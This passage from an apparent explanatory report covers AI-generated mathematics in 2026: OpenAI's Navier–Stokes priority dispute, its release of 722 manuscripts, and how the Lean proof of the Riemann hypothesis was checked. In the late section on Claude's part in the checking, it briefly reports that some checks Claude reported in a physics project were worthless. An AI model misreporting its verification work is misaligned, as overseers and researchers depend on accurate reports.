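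Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned more than that. When he heard that its proof used a force, he took it as a warning sign, because he knew of almost nobody else working on that route. He didn't believe a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four official statements, two of which allow a force. An agent that searched the literature for ways to prove statement C would soon have found the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. This makes an innocent explanation plausible, though it doesn't show what the staff knew when they chose where to send more agents.

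OpenAI can't have turned its resources to Navier–Stokes much before 3 September, the day Buckmaster wrote to one of its mathematicians. The agents finished on 5 September after 88 hours, so the first ones started on 1 September or shortly afterwards, and the Euler proof took about 50 hours. Buckmaster's email didn't name the problem, but a reader could have guessed it because he specializes in fluid equations. OpenAI says it made the move because of the Euler proof, which would be reason enough. Dated prompts and internal messages could show what its staff knew at the time. The company says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, while Buckmaster mentions seeing one.

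If the rumour did influence the choice of problem, the discovery was less independent than one would normally assume when two teams reach related results in the same week, though that influence alone would not make the proof a copy. OpenAI has recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler. Nobody else has claimed to have proved forced Navier–Stokes before 5 September.

The European Mathematical Society (2026) was more concerned about the people whose ideas both teams had used. On 10 September it called OpenAI's result a milestone but stressed that it followed a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, for this body of work.

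### The offer of authorship

Buckmaster says OpenAI made two proposals on 6 September. Under one, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write the paper on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that an internal model had found it. He says Bubeck told him twice that he wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined both offers. He recalls that Bubeck asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster said he would go public.

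Bubeck denies trying to take away Alpöge's credit for his own work, and says that Alpöge's job complicated any authorship of OpenAI's separate proof. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an extremely poor choice of words. Altman said that Bubeck and the team had acted with integrity and generosity. He said they had offered to let the pair announce first, to suggest that the pair receive the prize, and to let Buckmaster lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. Altman said the team had found it difficult to offer the same to an Anthropic employee, and that the employee wasn't willing to talk to them anyway.

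Both sides agree that OpenAI offered Buckmaster a leading role on a paper about its proof and withheld the same offer from Alpöge because of where he worked. They disagree about what Bubeck said and about whether OpenAI excluded Alpöge from something he had earned. The second question depends partly on whether OpenAI's system used any of the pair's work. If it used none, neither of them had contributed directly to the proof, and OpenAI was free to choose whom to invite. If it did use their work, Alpöge had as much right to credit as Buckmaster.

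In either case, an invitation on these terms fits badly with the usual meaning of authorship. An author answers for a paper's correctness, and Buckmaster had not seen the proof. OpenAI would have been offering him recognition for coming close to the result, along with the work of explaining it. Some emails and text messages from those days could confirm parts of the story. Unless somebody recorded the calls, the only evidence of what was said on them is the participants' memories.

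### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration about AI companies and mathematics on 11 September. One of them, Tao, writes in his 2026 post *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions. The signatories thought the matter too urgent for the kind of broad consultation that had preceded the Leiden Declaration. That earlier declaration, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, called in June for disclosure of AI use, proper attribution, human responsibility, open science and independent review.

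The medallists accept that AI can speed up genuine mathematical understanding, but they object to a race that rewards companies for announcing solutions quickly, with too little attention to readable arguments, attribution and careful review. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also see mathematics as a test case for other scientific and creative professions.

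Tao's signature stood out because he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao now wrote that the situation had become much worse. The same week, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun preparing before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers criticised the company.

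More than 7,000 people had signed the letter by 18 September. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, was not among them. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. At about the age of 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the differences between successive cubes (1, 7, 19, 37 and so on). The gaps between those numbers are 6, 12 and 18, which go up in equal steps. He didn't prove the theorem, but he understood the subject far better when he met it later at school.

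Gowers objects to the ranking of goals. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others have the opposite priorities. Gowers thinks the field has benefited from both, and he didn't want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that they had the wrong temperament. He discloses that he has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, and says the company has never paid him.

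Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed more sharply in his contribution to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding, and even of proof, have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. Nguyen doesn't necessarily see it as a fault if an AI system's output takes many people to interpret.

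The comparison is incomplete because mathematicians wrote the original classification proof over several decades, and the people who wrote each part understood it at the time. OpenAI's proof came from 88 hours of work by agents, and specialists had to start with the finished text. By November, outside mathematicians had made some progress, writing a two-part account of forced blow-up. The first part constructs a self-similar flow, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) corrects the remaining error with rapidly oscillating pulses.

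## OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI kept giving open problems to the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. By 21 September 2026 the model had resolved more than 100 of them, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the company's staff were debating how to tell mathematicians. On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub. They concern 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had tried, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

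Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model. In a note in the repository, the company warned that some of the results without a formal proof might contain errors, as Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

### One prompt per problem

For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents at once. Most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000 per result, or $37,000 to $372,000 for all 372. This estimate excludes failed attempts. If every attempt cost as much as a successful one, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

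OpenAI says the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. The full solutions make up about 6 per cent of all the problems tried. Including partial results raises the rate to about 9 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two figures may describe very different sets of problems, so the drop doesn't show that the model got worse. The new figure also takes failed attempts into account, which the early Erdős announcements didn't report.

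Mathematicians paid most attention to the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in the strip of complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all of these zeros have a real part of exactly ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the much weaker claim that none of them has a real part above some fixed number θ less than 1. Until October, mathematicians could only rule out zeros in a zone next to the strip's edge at 1, and that zone gets thinner and thinner further up the strip.

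For any such θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰. If θ were 0.8, the error in the estimate would be at most about 10¹⁶, or half a per cent. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is at most about 10¹⁰. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," according to TechSpot.

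Other manuscripts report a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and progress on the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium problem about which cubic equations have infinitely many solutions in fractions. None of them solves a Millennium problem, as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) notes.

### The sign error

On 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. The company said one of them contained a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

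One of the three manuscripts was about "Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds" and was supposed to confirm the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, for a family of eight-dimensional spaces. The conjecture predicts that certain abstractly defined features of a geometric space come from shapes inside it that polynomial equations can describe. Weil classes are features of this kind, and geometers have long used them to test the conjecture.

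The manuscript's folder in the repository is dated 18 September. If the model wrote it then, the error stood for 18 days inside the company and for less than a day after release. The model also wrote the two dependent papers before anyone had read this one. Human authors also build on their own unread results, but usually more slowly, which gives colleagues some time to read the first paper before the next one appears.

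By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level. On 12 November Buzzard still counted only three withdrawals. This is mildly encouraging, but five weeks is a short time, and probably few mathematicians have tried to build on these results yet.

The most important result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, follows from the Riemann hypothesis, because a real part of ½ is below 1. Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and Lean accepted it. This confirms that OpenAI's theorem is true, but not that OpenAI's arguments for it are sound. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the release contained two different proofs of the theorem, which makes it less likely that the same mistake invalidates both.

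### Lean code that proves something smaller

OpenAI published Lean code with many of the manuscripts and promised to add more. After the withdrawals, it listed 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts as formalised, or 42 per cent, the same share that Leech and colleagues gave on 10 October. On 12 November Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code on Xena. The two counts may differ because several manuscripts can concern one theorem.

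Buzzard also found that in around 38 of the 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, only that the code went with the paper. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalisations were incomplete.

His example is paper 194, on Lech's conjecture. Algebraists measure how irregular a shape is at a point with a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 at a smooth point and 2 where a curve crosses itself once. Sometimes one shape lies over another in a particularly even way, which algebraists call flat. Lech conjectured that a point on the upper shape then has at least the multiplicity of the point below it. According to the paper, this holds in every dimension and without the usual technical restrictions.

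The Lean code for paper 194 proves Corollary 5.4, an intermediate result. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself. The paper's proof of Lech's conjecture exists only in written form, but a reader who sees that the paper comes with Lean code that compiles could easily conclude that a computer has checked the conjecture too.

This is easier to miss than a badly worded formal statement, such as Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, because nothing in the code is wrong. To notice the gap, a person has to compare the main theorems in the paper with those in the code, the subject of the first of Buzzard's four questions. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not done these checks systematically, though he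 had no reason to expect the remaining papers to fail them.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the formalised papers are safer, because about 60 per cent of the manuscripts had no code and a single error would probably have turned up among those anyway. The better reason to trust the formalised results is that a proof with a wrong sign in a step that matters doesn't compile.

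### Who pays for the checking

One referee's report on each of the 722 manuscripts would take about 5,800 to 7,200 hours at Greiffenhagen's figure of eight to ten hours per report, or three to four years of full-time work for one person. The true figure is probably higher, because referees can't use an author's record to decide which parts to check less closely. Some long, technical papers also take years to review, as the mathematician Melissa Lee points out in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

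When Lean code proves the main theorem, a referee can check that the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the paper instead of reading every step of the proof. Counterexamples, which make up 78 of the 372 results according to Leech and colleagues, are also often quicker to check than general proofs because the reader needs to examine only one object. But several hundred general proofs have no complete formal check.

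Many of the manuscripts are hard to read. A senior colleague of Lee's found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to follow the proof. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee queried GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about the release, and its output described at least one of the major results as a serious hallucination. Models sometimes label sound proofs as wrong, so a person still has to read the proof of that result.

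Poor citation adds to the burden. In August, experts went through a paper of nearly 250 pages on earlier results by OpenAI's Astra. They told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, though OpenAI's press release had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. Tracing such ideas takes a specialist who knows the recent literature, often the person whose work the model used.

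OpenAI paid for the computing, but referees usually work unpaid, on their own or their universities' time. Most of the burden of checking therefore falls on people who had no say in the release.

A doctoral student may spend several years on one problem, which a supervisor has chosen because it is open and looks solvable. If a proof appears elsewhere in the third year, the student will get little credit for a second one, because credit customarily goes to the first. A group of symplectic geometers, who study the geometry behind classical mechanics, wrote Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026) because they think AI affects students the most, both professionally and psychologically. They say mathematicians must remain the only judges of which questions matter and which results are interesting.

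On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for universities and funders to put students and early-career mathematicians first, and for departments to change how they reward different kinds of scholarly work. A student who explained one of OpenAI's proofs might then get more credit than today. The participants recognised that the changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty, who are also the people with the expertise to check the manuscripts.

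### The advisory group

OpenAI had taken advice before the release. After the Fields medallists' declaration, it approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to form an independent group instead, and the mathematicians invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Gowers, Vakil, Wood, the physicist Edward Witten and Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers of First Proof. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its members are unpaid and have no power over what companies do.

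Some mathematicians doubted that they should help at all. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), Martin Hairer, who had backed the declaration, answered that mathematicians can hardly complain about low standards if they refuse to explain how to do better. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. He expected the companies to use the group's statements for publicity, and admitted that nine people can't represent the whole profession. Jerome Buzzi replied to his post that if OpenAI had cared about academic standards, it could easily have hired academics to help meet them.

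The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's release. The paper first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that continue, it recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, a journal submission and talks. If nobody understands the result yet, the company should release it as soon as possible and support the people who will have to make sense of it.

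OpenAI said it had drawn on the advice. It followed some of it.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Declined, saying such tests help it develop tools for science |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was looking at alternatives |
| Publish the prompt and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
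| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave figures on the number of problems attempted |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what is missing | Published Lean code for about two-fifths of the manuscripts |
| Search the literature, cite related ideas and write readable proofs | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Fund human understanding through independent nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

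OpenAI put off much of the literature search and rewriting, the work that would have saved experts the most time. AGMAI had pointed out that a company can use its own models to improve a first draft substantially, and that it should not leave this to mathematicians. The group accepted that models might not reach the standard of a human author, but held that companies should still try. An average result cost perhaps a few hundred dollars, so OpenAI could have afforded another round of machine editing.

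AGMAI wants existing nonprofits to distribute the funding, so that a company doesn't steer mathematicians towards its own results. It also raised a concern about access to powerful models, which Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, explains as a fear that science will split into ranks according to who has the best tools. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) also thinks access matters, and that companies would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician fair access to their best models than by releasing results themselves.

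### All at once or in stages

AGMAI's own first principle supports a quick release, because while a solution stays secret, other people keep working on a problem that a company has already solved. This was a worry after 21 September, when mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 problems but not which ones. Any student might have been spending the autumn on one of them. At ten manuscripts a week, OpenAI would have taken about 72 weeks to publish them all, and people working on the problems in the last batch would have lost well over a year.

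A full release also lets specialists in different fields check their own papers at the same time, and lets outsiders judge the model by its ordinary output as well as its best. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues more broadly that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand mathematics rather than keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working, though he shares his colleagues' fear for their jobs. He thinks the aim is to enlarge public knowledge, whether people or machines make the discoveries.

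One argument for releasing the manuscripts in stages is that a field may have only a few people who can judge a given proof, and they can't read faster when more proofs arrive. If OpenAI had first released the papers that others depend on, people might have found the sign error before the two dependent papers came out. Waiting until the Lean code was finished would have spared readers the confusion over papers such as the one on Lech's conjecture.

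Releasing the manuscripts in stages, however, would have spread the same hours of reading over a longer time. It would have reduced the total only if OpenAI had done more of the work before each batch. OpenAI could also have published the list of solved problems first and the proofs later. Students would then have known which problems to avoid, but nobody could have checked the solutions or built on them until the proofs came out, and OpenAI would have claimed priority without showing a proof.

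Most of the practical complaints are about the condition of the manuscripts and would apply even to a batch of ten. A few extra weeks of citation searches, rewriting and formalisation would have addressed many of them and done little harm to anyone working on the same problems. AGMAI similarly advises the company to improve the papers first and then release them promptly, with a clear statement of what Lean has checked. If formalisation would cause an unacceptable delay, AGMAI prefers publication without it.

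The Association for Human Mathematics rejects the claim that the release advances mathematics at all, so no timetable would satisfy it. On 7 October AHM (2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice, the request to stop testing closed models on advanced problems. The association is right about that, but it leaves out that AGMAI also wanted existing results released as soon as possible.

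## How 17 million lines of proof of the Riemann hypothesis were checked

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code with no written argument, so mathematicians had to start checking it by running the code. Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts, by contrast, had a written argument but no complete computer check.

### What the hypothesis claims

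For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, it is about 1.645. Euler discovered that multiplying one factor 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) for each prime p gives the same value, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended it to all complex numbers except 1, where it becomes infinite. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find. It also has infinitely many other zeros, one of them near ½ + 14.13i. According to the hypothesis, all these other zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

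Alpöge's code also proves the same claim for the Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. One of them, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, concerns how the primes divide between those that leave a remainder of 1 and those that leave 3 when divided by 4. Mathematicians call the claim for Dirichlet L-functions the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that some also use the name for broader families of functions, which the code does not cover.

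### Six weeks with Claude

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though the attempt produced a smaller result on the zeros of the zeta function. Alpöge's own timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and Tao says he used an internal model. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge went back and forth with Claude many times and that his expertise played a major role, whereas OpenAI got most of its October results from a single prompt each.

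The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The proof requires bounding the number of points on such a curve. Stepanov did this by building polynomials of low degree that vanish to high multiplicity at all the points he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, counted with multiplicity, so it can vanish to multiplicity 3 at no more than 4 points. Mathematicians recognise multiplicity by differentiating. For example, (x − 2)³ has a root of multiplicity 3 at 2, where the polynomial and its first two derivatives are all zero. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knew what multiplicity should mean for the ordinary primes.

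Alpöge recalls steering the work first towards a simple setting where two ideas could combine, and then towards the right counterpart of that setting for the primes. He credits Claude with the decisive step of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way to turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge also mentions an argument OpenAI had published, which he recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

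Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him towards the end and that he has little mastery of some of the theory it used. Claude also compiled the timeline, so the public evidence for who contributed what consists of Alpöge's memory and Claude's summary.

Alpöge had the result on 16 November but waited until the 20th to announce it because of a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before he announced it. He called the timing horrible and said the cynical explanation for it was false.

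Alpöge's four-page note only sketches the ideas. He wrote that a prose version written with Claude had passed 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate, so he released only the code, which anyone with a large enough computer could use to check the proof. Thomas Bloom said the page count surprised him more than the claim itself. Three days later, Alpöge admitted that the figure was a joke and that he had been trying to make the text long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the text has about 60,000 pages. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the page count.

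### A statement that was already in Mathlib

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities addressed the same four questions in their certificate.

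For the first question, they could point to a statement already in Mathlib. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. The formula has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same detail that causes the error in Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ an arbitrary value there.

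The formal statement is easy to read, but it depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) formalised the theory of the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes unless all its terms share a factor. If the definitions of these functions had been wrong, proofs of such well-known facts would probably have failed. The paper came out in 2025, so nobody could have adapted the statement to suit Alpöge's proof.

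Volunteers also tested the statement by deriving a known consequence from it. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. Somebody had already formalised the step from Mathlib's statement to Robin's inequality. According to Maier, the volunteers combined this step with Alpöge's proof, and the result passed the checks. If Mathlib's statement had been subtly weaker than the real hypothesis, the step would probably have failed.

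The four statements about L-functions had no such history. Alpöge's library defines them in a file of its own, which readers can see in the online map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. For the other four, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published the Lean statements with an explanation of why they mean what they should. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to that explanation and to other people's checks.

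Buzzard's other recent example, Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, was much less reassuring. He wrote on Xena that by far the strongest evidence that its formal statement was correct was that Axiom's code proves it. An error in the definitions would probably make the statement false, and then no proof would compile. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker than having experts read the definitions beforehand.

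### Compiling 175,187 files

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. To find out, someone has to run a stranger's program. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled Alpöge's code first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules (single files of Lean code) compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Jay (2026) reports in *Riemann proof code slashed by 99.5 per cent*, an article in Chinese, that the job took 21 hours on a powerful machine rented from Amazon.

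Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 related ones with the official copies. They matched byte for byte, so the proof does not rely on an altered version of the library.

After compiling a proof, Lean can export the whole of it as one long file of definitions and logical steps. This file contains no program that could interfere with a checker. Alpöge's is 61.6 gigabytes. Sutherland published it along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. By 21 November, dozens of people had compiled the library, one of them in a sandbox with no network connection, and they all got the same exported file.

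### Matching the theorem to the statement

Buzzard's third question is whether the theorem the code proves is the one people have read. With 175,187 files, seeing a theorem called riemannHypothesis at the end isn't enough to answer it.

Community members wrote a short file called the challenge. It contains the five statements, with "sorry" in place of each proof, and imports only Mathlib. A program called Comparator then checked that the theorems in Alpöge's library match those in the challenge, including all the definitions they use. Con-leche, a separate proof checker, has its own version of this comparison and also found that all five matched. So a person needs to read only the challenge and the parts of Mathlib it depends on, however messy the other 17 million lines are.

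Comparator also looks at the axioms. Sutherland had Lean list every axiom on which the five theorems depend, and got the three standard ones:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- It is always possible to choose an element from a collection that isn't empty.
- When someone sorts objects into classes, two related objects belong to the same class.

Mathematicians use all three routinely, and much of Mathlib depends on them.

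An axiom audit of this kind shows that the proof has no gaps. Alpöge's library contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, by Maier's count, and the audit would have listed any missing proof or extra axiom in those that the main theorem uses. Unlike the formalisations of the unit distance proof, which assume two older results, the Riemann code assumes none. However, an audit cannot reveal a badly worded statement, and it is only as reliable as the kernel that accepted the steps.

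### Seven checkers

To rule out a faulty kernel, people ran the proof through several checkers that different programmers had written in different languages. Most of the results below come from Sutherland. The result for con-ron comes from the communities' certificate, and the results for the two versions of Tenet come from Jay.

| Checker | Written in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker (Lean's own kernel) | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
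| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them after Sutherland raised a time limit |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | Accepted the exported proof |
| Tenet | C# | Accepted the whole proof |
| tenet-jvm | Java | Accepted the whole proof |

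No checker rejected the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean on 20 November stopped before accepting or rejecting it because they didn't support one construction in the code. Sutherland got his result with a newer version of con-leche.

According to Maier, Lean's own kernels were still checking the complete exported file on Sutherland's machine on the morning of 22 November, a day after the certificate. Comparator hadn't finished its last stage either, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. Lean's kernel had already accepted every module separately, so a rejection was unlikely. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero".

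A much shorter proof soon made these slow runs less important. Volunteers had tried to trim the original by deleting unused code, but they could remove at most 8 per cent, and the result never compiled. They also found that the final argument makes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including whole theories missing from Mathlib. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five statements. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000.

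The compact edition compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with Lean's default kernel, a hardened variant of that kernel and four external checkers. All six finished and accepted it within five hours, and Sutherland got the same result on two machines. The compact edition gave people a new set of files to check, but it is a rewrite that follows the original argument, so it is not a second proof in the mathematical sense.

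On 20 November Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had told him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Nobody could run this draft through a kernel, so specialists then had to work out how serious the problems were.

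### The bugs of summer 2026

Lean's checkers were in unusually good condition that November because people had found serious faults in them a few months earlier. Lean's developers had long advised users to check important proofs with external checkers as well as the official kernel, and they had seldom found a bug that affected soundness. Then AI models became very good at finding such bugs. Breitner recalls that the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July was followed in August by a short spike of bugs in the kernel, the external checkers and other proof assistants. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel bugs could also affect exported proofs unless the user ran an external checker too.

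The developers fixed the bugs and let users recheck a project with all the bundled checkers using a single command. They also began simplifying Lean's logic so that checkers would be easier to write. By December, a public site was comparing 36 checkers.

Using more checkers makes it less likely that they all share a bug, but Breitner wanted one that was proven never to accept a false statement. On 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he gave it up after a few weeks.

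His next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it could accept. The proof interprets each type in Lean as a set, and each object of that type as a member of the set. A statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. A false statement corresponds to an empty set, so it can have no proof. The proof about con-leche shows that everything it accepts fits this interpretation. This rules out programming mistakes that would let a false statement through, without slowing the checker. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, according to de Moura.

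The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version of it, so a bug in Lean's compiler could still cause a wrong verdict. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in one compiler is very unlikely to be in the other.

Very large proofs are still hard to check. Sutherland estimates that repeating the full Comparator check on the original proof takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. In October, de Moura cited one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and said the current way of running external checkers would not scale to them.

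### Claude's part in the checking

Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude also wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and models from one family may miss the same errors, so these checks may not be fully independent. In his physics project, Matthew Schwartz found that some of the checks Claude reported were worthless.

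Claude Code's role in the runs matters little, because a checker gives the same result whoever starts it. Claude Code installed the programs, started them and collected the output. It could in principle have misreported a result, but Sutherland published his logs, the exported proof and the commands. Anyone with a fast machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes without any AI.

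Con-leche is harder to trust, because Claude could have made the same mistake in the checker as in the proof. The consistency proof largely answers this worry, because Lean's official kernel has checked that proof and nobody needs to trust Claude's programming. Someone still has to read the formal statement of the consistency theorem and confirm that it expresses the right property, which is Buzzard's first question again. The kernel had also had bugs a few weeks earlier, though these matter here only if one of them affected the consistency proof.

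The case for the Riemann proof is only slightly weaker without con-leche and con-ron. Lean's own kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accepted the proof, and Lean users had relied on these three checkers for years. Comparator had confirmed by a separate method that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

The checkers cannot test what a statement means, so Claude's involvement would have been a bigger problem if Claude had also written the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. People had written and reviewed that statement beforehand. The four statements about L-functions, however, come from the library that Alpöge wrote with Claude, so explanations by outsiders like Rubinstein matter more for those.

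### What still rests on trust

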